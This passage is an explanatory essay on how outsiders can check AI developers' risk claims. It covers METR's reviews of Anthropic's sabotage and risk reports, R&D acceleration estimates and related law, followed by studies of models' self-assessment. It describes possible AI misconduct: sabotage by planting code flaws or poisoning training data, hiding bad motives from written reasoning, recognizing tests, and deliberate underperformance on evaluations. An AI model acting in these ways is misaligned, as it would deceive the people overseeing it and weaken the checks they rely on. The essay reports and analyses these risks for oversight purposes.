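Outsiders can't rerun a test to check many of the claims in a system card or risk report, such as that a capability is "below threshold", a behavior is "rare" or a risk is "low". They can only examine the evidence and judge whether it supports the claim. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes with extensive access to internal material. These reviews cover only one company, which agreed to the scrutiny, so other developers' conclusions may well be weaker.

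### How four arguments add up to "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its conclusions from numbered claims. One is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model having seriously harmful goals that nobody has noticed) is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment assessment of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with adversarially designed training, and separately based on how it trained the current models.

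None of the arguments reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35% (both values are invented), and that a reader starts from even odds. The odds are then 0.25 for each of the stronger arguments and 0.54 for each of the weaker ones. If the four are independent, the combined odds are

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018,

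or a probability of about 1.8%. If all four come from the same underlying evidence, the probability stays near 20%. Models that recognize tests could weaken several of the arguments at once, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations.

### October 2025: an answer that changed under questioning

In its first report of this kind, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also assessed nine routes to sabotage, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

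For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal team's critique, samples from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked follow-up questions in writing and in calls.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. It fully accepted the claim about unreliability but only "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Anthropic had applied a finding about complex tasks to simple ones. Opus 4 might be able to leave a bad motive out of its written reasoning even if it couldn't sabotage an experiment without leaving traces. It might also recognize a test without reasoning about it. Clean transcripts and good behavior in tests would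 then be weaker evidence than Anthropic had assumed.

Some of the supporting evidence had little to do with the claims. Anthropic cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) as a sign that it had limited ability to carry out complex plans. METR considered the two largely unrelated, which seems right because a very capable person can also be easy to trick. Anthropic also cited exercises in which auditors found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that the flaw was broad and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

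The questions about training were the most productive. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, so the error affected how much anyone could trust its reasoning as evidence. Readers could not have found the mistake from the published report, and Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed it until METR asked.

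Anthropic fixed many other problems before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. METR managed to interview only one employee to test Anthropic's checklist answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Anthropic redacted those estimates from the public report. METR thought this appropriate and judged Anthropic's redactions in general small and reasonable.

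### March and May 2026: a revised report and an unsupported conclusion

METR next reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, again with access to an unredacted text and other internal materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence in the February version as generally clear, though it would have liked more analysis in some places. When METR (2026) published its findings on March 12, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March version. Until Anthropic did so, anyone who downloaded the report would get a different text from the one METR had most recently assessed. Like a benchmark score, an endorsement of a written argument should therefore include the version and date it applies to.

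The next review was much more critical. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. To illustrate the sampling problem with invented numbers, if none of 20 respondents reported a large speedup, as many as 14% of all staff could still be experiencing one, at a 95% confidence level.

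METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which did not account for AI substantially speeding up research before being able to fully automate it. Evidence that models cannot replace researchers does not rule out that they could make researchers much faster, and faster progress might bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had planned for.

The section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it was still not easy to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey, none of which was public. METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations, and it expected Anthropic to issue a correction about the survey. METR's verdict was about the quality of the argument. It is not evidence that the risk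 was high, because Anthropic could have been right for reasons it had not written down.

### August to November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report changed several ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

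METR reviewed the misalignment and research sections separately, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review of this kind can find weak inferences, but it is unlikely to find a false premise like the one METR found a year earlier by asking about training.

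METR examined the research section in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR relied on this evidence and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

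The public August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

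This criticism is fair, even though the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. A reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2 or 1.97. If an estimate of 1.97 had about the same relative uncertainty as METR's own later benchmark analysis, the true figure would have had a 46% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would make that chance somewhat lower, but "not yet" suggests much more confidence than is justified even after that adjustment.

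METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so in METR's view the company may have understated the acceleration in R&D.

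### What METR measured, and how far readers can check it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
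|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including private evidence | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

The interval in the top row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. METR suggests the 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The public figures alone are compatible with almost no acceleration, so the case for a doubling depends heavily on evidence that readers cannot see.

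*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Including them also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

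METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. This matters because "a factor of 2" can mean either the total speedup or the speedup due to AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. On METR's central figures, Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast as before even though AI had not yet doubled the pace. A risk report should state which one its figure measures.

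Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its objections to the earlier survey. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the polls and METR's estimate need not conflict. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's simple model, human work and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

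√(labor × experimental computing).

If computing stays the same, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a tenfold speedup. This agrees with the polls, but the assumptions are loose enough that they could easily have led to a different result.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged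 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research is useful to competitors, but it is also the evidence a sceptical reader would most want. In 2025, METR described Anthropic's redactions as small. A year later, when the question mattered much more, METR told readers that they were relying on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed two reasons for caution about that judgment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, and criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

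Press coverage sometimes left out METR's qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding as AI systems developing around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and METR called the link to broader abilities uncertain.

### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

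Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

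On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong. Expecting a doubling is enough under the policy, but the announcement leaves METR's question about the July models unanswered.

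The choice of baseline could decide that question. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, but the policy refers to the *fastest sustained* rate. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.6 by the policy's. Readers would need the underlying figures to settle this.

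### Bad news under a reassuring headline

A card can also contain an unfavorable result that its summary plays down. When Simula analyzed Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it drew attention to a roughly sevenfold rise in the model compromising safety research tasks. Anthropic had disclosed the increase, but under a reassuring headline. Someone who read only the headline would have missed the increase, which matters especially to a company planning to use its models for safety research.

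A sevenfold rise is more alarming when it rests on many cases. If a model compromised one task and its successor compromised seven in the same number of independent trials, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. With 10 and 70 cases, chance would almost certainly not explain the difference. The base rate matters too, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. In the first case, "rare" could still be a fair description despite the bad trend. A good summary would therefore give both rates and the number of trials alongside a word like "rare".

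In Anthropic's defense, the card included the unfavorable result, which is how Simula could criticize the framing. Simula also found that the card disclosed more than competitors' cards on some points. Counting embarrassing passages would be a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that never ran the test, or kept the result private, would give critics nothing to quote. But disclosing the result doesn't excuse the headline, because most readers of a document hundreds of pages long will see little beyond the headline.

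### Errors and their correction

Some errors in cards need no judgment to identify. Anthropic's changelogs record the false statement about training data for Opus 4.5 and the wrong effort setting for Fable 5 described earlier. The card for Claude Mythos Preview also had a mislabeled plot of honesty results. A wrong label on a chart comparing models can reverse the comparison even when every number is correct. Changelogs let readers who have quoted a figure find out that it changed. But they cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a card with a long list of corrections may be more accurate than one with none.

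In a more serious correction, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that classifiers meant to catch help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic then raised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though ai.rud.is notes that the new rating was still no higher than "low".

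Anthropic based its February conclusion on the assumption that the safeguards covered more than they did. Checking the reasoning alone would not have revealed the error, because the argument could have been sound if the classifiers had been running, so someone had to check the systems themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for revising a published conclusion, but the gap had gone unnoticed for most of a year, and the February report had already given readers the lower rating.

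### What the law requires

California and the European Union both regulate these documents, but neither makes every error in a system card punishable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publicly summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, either in a system card or in another document. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

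SB 53 prohibits developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models or about their management of that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

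Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An inflated coding score would normally fall outside this definition. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to prosecute, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

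Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Before releasing one of the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. METR similarly recommended in 2025 that Anthropic identify the evidence that would change its conclusion. Signatories must also update the report if they have reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

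The code has no penalties of its own, but the AI Act does. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A misleading sentence in a public card does not automatically violate that rule.

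Anthropic made its November 10 statement in a document that carries stricter liability than a system card. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors who buy shares sold under a materially false registration statement can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

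## Whether models can report their own capabilities

A model's claims about its own abilities are easier to check than a developer's conclusions about risk, because a tester can ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task, have it try, and compare the estimate with the result. Researchers have done this with coding, mathematics and science questions, and the models nearly always predicted more success than they achieved. Their estimates also poorly predicted which tasks they would fail. The models tested were released before summer 2026, and many are much older, so current models may estimate their abilities more accurately.

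### Overstating success and ranking tasks

A model can be too optimistic overall, or it can fail to tell the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Overconfidence measures the excess optimism. If a model gives task *i* a chance of success *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails, then over *n* tasks

overconfidence = (Σ *p*ᵢ)/*n* − (Σ *y*ᵢ)/*n*.

The ability to tell tasks apart is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To calculate it, a tester pairs every solved task with every failed one and counts how often the solved task had the higher estimate:

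AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs)/(all pairs).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here is an invented set of five tasks.

| Task | Predicted chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Solved |
| B | 90% | Failed |
| C | 85% | Solved |
| D | 75% | Failed |
| E | 65% | Failed |

The predictions average 82%, but the model solved only 40% of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 42 percentage points. Pairing each of the two solved tasks with each of the three failed ones gives six pairs. Only C and B are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, which means the model ranks the tasks well despite its overconfidence.

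A user with a record of past results could subtract 42 points from every estimate, which would lower the average estimate to 40% and leave the AUROC at 0.83. A model that estimated 40% for every task would have zero overconfidence but an AUROC of 0.5, and no such correction would help the user decide which tasks to give it.

### Predictions before and during coding work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both quantities in three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now just over a year old.

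The researchers first tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task and, separately, attempted it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. The more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their own success than the weaker ones. More capable Claude models overestimated less and distinguished the tasks better than weaker Claude models, but most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing them than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers had to switch off the models' private reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. The same models might therefore give different estimates with reasoning on.

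In the next experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract earned $1 if the model solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

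Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and earned roughly zero. The difference had little to do with ranking contracts by likelihood of success, since Sonnet's AUROC did not improve. Declining more contracts can raise profits even without better ranking. Suppose a model can complete half the contracts it is offered, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts 60% of the contracts it could complete and 40% of those it couldn't, its average profit per offer is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 cents. If it accepts everything, it earns nothing on average.

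The models chose reasonably given their own estimates, weighing gains against losses as the standard economic model describes, so their losses came from overestimating their chances of success. Experience only partly corrected these estimates. After failing about half their tasks, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

The last experiment used 499 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which takes many steps. Ten models gave a new estimate after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. For most models, the estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved the AUROC, but later rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail,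 which pushed it below its starting level. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. Reasoning models did no better than the others, even though this experiment left their reasoning on.

Overconfidence is a nuisance for customers, but it could help an evaluator catch a model that underperforms on purpose. Suppose a model predicts it can solve 80% of a test, can actually solve 50%, and targets a score of 40%. If it tries to answer only a random half of the questions correctly, because half of 80% is 40%, it will score about 25%. Barkan and colleagues think this kind of shortfall would have been large enough to detect in the models they tested.

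People are often bad at predicting their own results too. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models ranked their own successes about as well as humans did, or better. They had no human baseline for coding, so their experiments don't show whether programmers would have predicted their own results more accurately.

### Reviewing a finished patch

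Predicting success should be easier once the work is done. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with three models that are now about a year old. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines across four files. A separate agent running on the same model then read the proposed patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

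| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Overconfidence (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | +38 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +55 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +34 | 0.55 |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval around Gemini's 22% runs only from about 14% to 30%. Gemini's estimates were even further off before any work began, averaging 99%. The AUROC figures are much less certain. GPT-5.2-Codex's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the model may have had some ability to spot bad patches or none.

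All three models ranked tasks slightly better before work began than after seeing the patch. None of the differences is significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: a patch that looks sensible distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. On one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the fix depended on a setting's exact name, which it could not look up. The reviewing agent, which saw the finished patch, called the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

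The reviewers could read the code but not run it. An agent that can run a project's tests has much better evidence, so these results apply most to work without tests.

Asking the reviewer to find bugs, instead of judging whether the patch was correct, lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. This could reflect better judgment or just uniformly lower estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones, so the new prompt did little more than subtract a constant, as in the five-task example. Gemini's fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two models seem to have become better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Asking for bugs also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

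Models' favoritism toward their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches more highly, but Gemini preferred GPT's patches and was still far too optimistic.

### Choosing to solve or hand over

Users may care less about a percentage than about whether a model asks for help when it should. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models 490 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions, and let them either solve each one or delegate it to a stronger system. The models came from six families, including GPT-5 (now 16 months old), Gemini 3.1 (ten months old) and the open-weight Qwen3 and Llama 3. Every model chose to solve more problems than it answered correctly in a separate test where it had to attempt all of them, and some almost never delegated.

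However, choosing to attempt a problem is a weaker claim than predicting success. If a model estimated a 60% chance of solving each problem, attempted them all and solved 60%, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but this comparison would still show a 40-point gap. Yang and colleagues also point out that a model could delegate the right number of problems but pick the wrong ones. The result shows that the models seldom asked for help, which is consistent with the other evidence of overconfidence but adds little to it.

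*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models would ask for help more sensibly if they knew their own track record. Most of the 16 models are open-weight. The only leading proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is about a year and a half old, and several of the others are over two years old. Wang identified each model's weakest subjects, then gave it tasks involving those subjects under four conditions.

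| Condition | Tasks in weak subjects that the model attempted alone and got wrong |
|---|---|
| No information about its record | 60.0% |
| Given its own past scores | 60.5% |
| Given its scores and told how to use them | 51.4% |
| A separate program hands over tasks in weak subjects | 14.3% |

Telling the models their scores made no difference, which suggests that pasting a model card into a prompt would not help. The drop in the last row is large partly because a task that the program hands over no longer counts as the model's failure, even if the helper also gets it wrong. When Wang used a helper that was right about half the time, the combined system's success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real but much smaller gain.

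MIRROR deserves less weight than the other studies. Wang worked alone, and some figures in the text do not match the tables. For example, the text gives the highest failure rate without help as 93.7%, but the results table lists a model at 100%. The benchmark's headline "gap" compares accuracy in two question formats, so it does not measure overconfidence as defined above. A more direct comparison does suggest overconfidence. On questions that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%.

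### When a model claims too little

Models sometimes underestimate their chances too. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an agent also estimated the chance of success partway through a task, using the record of the work so far. Three quarters of the way through, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had dropped to 17%, although 27% of its attempts would succeed. The low estimates were no better than the earlier high ones at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, because estimates fell for both.

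An independent researcher reported a much more extreme case with the same model, in an informal experiment posted on a forum. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chances of solving 12 multiplication problems, the longest of which involved two 14-digit numbers. It gave itself less than a 1% chance on the longest ones, then got all 12 right without tools. The post includes one 27-digit answer, which is correct.

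The estimates were less wrong than they look. With a plain prompt, the model gave up on the long problems, so a chance of under 1% was about right. It solved all 12 only when the prompt forbade giving up and required it to use two methods and get matching answers. The number of digits it could handle depended on how it was prompted, much as a benchmark score does, and its estimate apparently left out how much a more demanding prompt would help. The evidence is also thin, because there were only four runs per condition, the researcher discarded an outlier each time, and the tests used an ordinary chat website where an outsider cannot control the hidden instructions.

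A user who believes a model when it says "I can't do that" may miss something the model can do. Asking the model to try usually takes little effort, provided the user can check the answer.

### Whether the knowledge comes from inside

The strong case for self-reports is that a model has privileged access to facts about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second model predicted it. Both had learned from the same examples, so the first model's advantage had to come from something else.

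A model may predict its answer to a question by starting to work out the answer, since the start of that computation will resemble what it would really do. This would count as privileged access, because an outsider with different weights cannot run the same computation, but it need not be anything like a person examining their own thoughts. It might not help with a long coding task, where the model can't run through hundreds of steps before making its estimate. The models in that experiment are also more than two years old.

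Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models' behavior rather than their self-descriptions, since a model trained on human writing can imitate introspection without doing any. The test borrows from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by opting out of a difficult choice. For each question, the model can either answer or pass it to a teammate whose past results it can see. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. If a model has a usable signal of its own confidence, it should answer the questions it would get right and pass the others to its teammate.

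Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier answers to the same questions, after adjusting for clues visible to an outsider, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for the science questions, people's difficulty ratings. Many models' choices were still related to their earlier answers, and newer models did better. But the strongest correlation was only 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

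Whether a model got a question right is a noisy measure of how confident it was. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman used the spread of those probabilities instead, and the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. This is reasonable evidence that some models have an internal confidence signal and use it a little. Habits from training may hide part of the effect, since some models rarely passed on a question even when their teammate had a perfect record.

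In a second game, Ackerman told models, sometimes falsely, that their earlier answer to a question had been wrong and asked for a different one without showing them the original. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would have answered and avoid that answer. Some recent models did this slightly more often than chance variation would explain, and for the GPT models, none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the result.

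### What training on self-prediction teaches

If models are poor at predicting themselves, developers could train them to do better. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, after building a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior. Some ask whether changing a prompt would alter the model's answer, and others ask how often a feature would appear in its output. The researchers found the correct answers by running the model several times. The 18 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026, so these are the most recent results of this kind.

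Raw accuracy can mislead on such questions. If changing the prompt alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer:

skill = model's score − simple rule's score.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 1, but the highest possible skill is 0.5, because always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time. The models did better than a comparison with 1 suggests, though they still made simple mistakes. In one example, GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change its answer, but the addition changed it from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten.

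Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of Python's built-in functions, because that is the usual way to write such code. It used that function in only one of five runs, so a sensible guess about programmers in general was a poor prediction of its own behavior.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three open-weight models on questions of this kind. All three improved, including on source material not used in training. This shows that training can improve self-prediction, but not where the improvement comes from. A model might learn to use some internal signal, or it might learn general patterns, for instance that misleading statements often change answers to arithmetic problems.

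Zeng and colleagues tested whether training had improved the models' access to their own internal signals by having the trained models predict each other's behavior. If it had, Llama should have predicted its own behavior better than Qwen did. But Qwen, the stronger model, sometimes predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Qwen must have relied on information available from outside Llama, so Zeng and colleagues interpreted the gains from training as better knowledge of behavior, not as evidence of access to internal signals.

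This reading is sound, but it does not rule out inner access. A weak model with some private information about itself could still predict its own behavior less accurately than a stronger model without any, just as a good doctor may predict a patient's recovery better than the patient can. In another pairing, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage at predicting their own behavior on one kind of question. Binder and colleagues' result may therefore hold for some models and questions but not others.

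Yang and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they rewarded small Qwen and OLMo models for choosing correctly between solving a problem and delegating it. Qwen3-4B's score for these choices in mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, with no loss of problem-solving ability. The score weighs both choices equally, and 1 is perfect. To check whether the trained models had merely learned which problems are hard in general, they compared the models' choices on 722 coding problems with the success rates of an unrelated model, OLMoE.

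The choices correlated much more strongly with each Qwen model's own success rate (0.22 to 0.32 after adjusting for OLMoE's) than with OLMoE's (0.04 to 0.09 after the reverse adjustment), so the training taught the models something specific to themselves. But the training labels recorded what each model had solved, and another model could learn from those records too. Comparing the Qwen models with a different model trained on their records would have been a harder test than using OLMoE's success rates.

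### Descriptions of an older model

A model's description of itself may echo training text about its predecessors. Developers can correct this with further training, but only for abilities they have measured and thought to include, so the description will omit any new ability that nobody has noticed.

Training on old text would, by itself, make models underestimate their abilities, since older models could do less. This fits the multiplication case, as earlier language models were notoriously bad at long arithmetic. But most measured errors are overestimates, so old text cannot be the main reason models overstate their chances on coding tasks. Those estimates may reflect training that rewards a confident tone, or people writing about bugs they fixed far more often than bugs they gave up on. The experiments described here don't show which explanation is correct.

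Yang and colleagues observed a related problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce correct solve-or-delegate labels for science questions. The model's choices matched the labels more and more closely, but the labels described its abilities before training, and the training was destroying its ability to solve the problems. It ended up with about a fifth of its original accuracy and an outdated self-assessment. Training with reinforcement learning avoided this problem. The case is artificial because the researchers supplied the outdated description, but it shows that a model's account of itself does not automatically change with its abilities.

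Testers could check directly whether text about earlier AI systems causes the same error by using tasks on which a new model and its predecessor differ. They would ask the new model whether it can do each task and count how often its wrong answers would have been right for the old model. To establish the cause, a developer would also need to train two copies of a model, one with the text about earlier systems and one without it. None of the studies above includes either comparison.

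### Reports of tendencies

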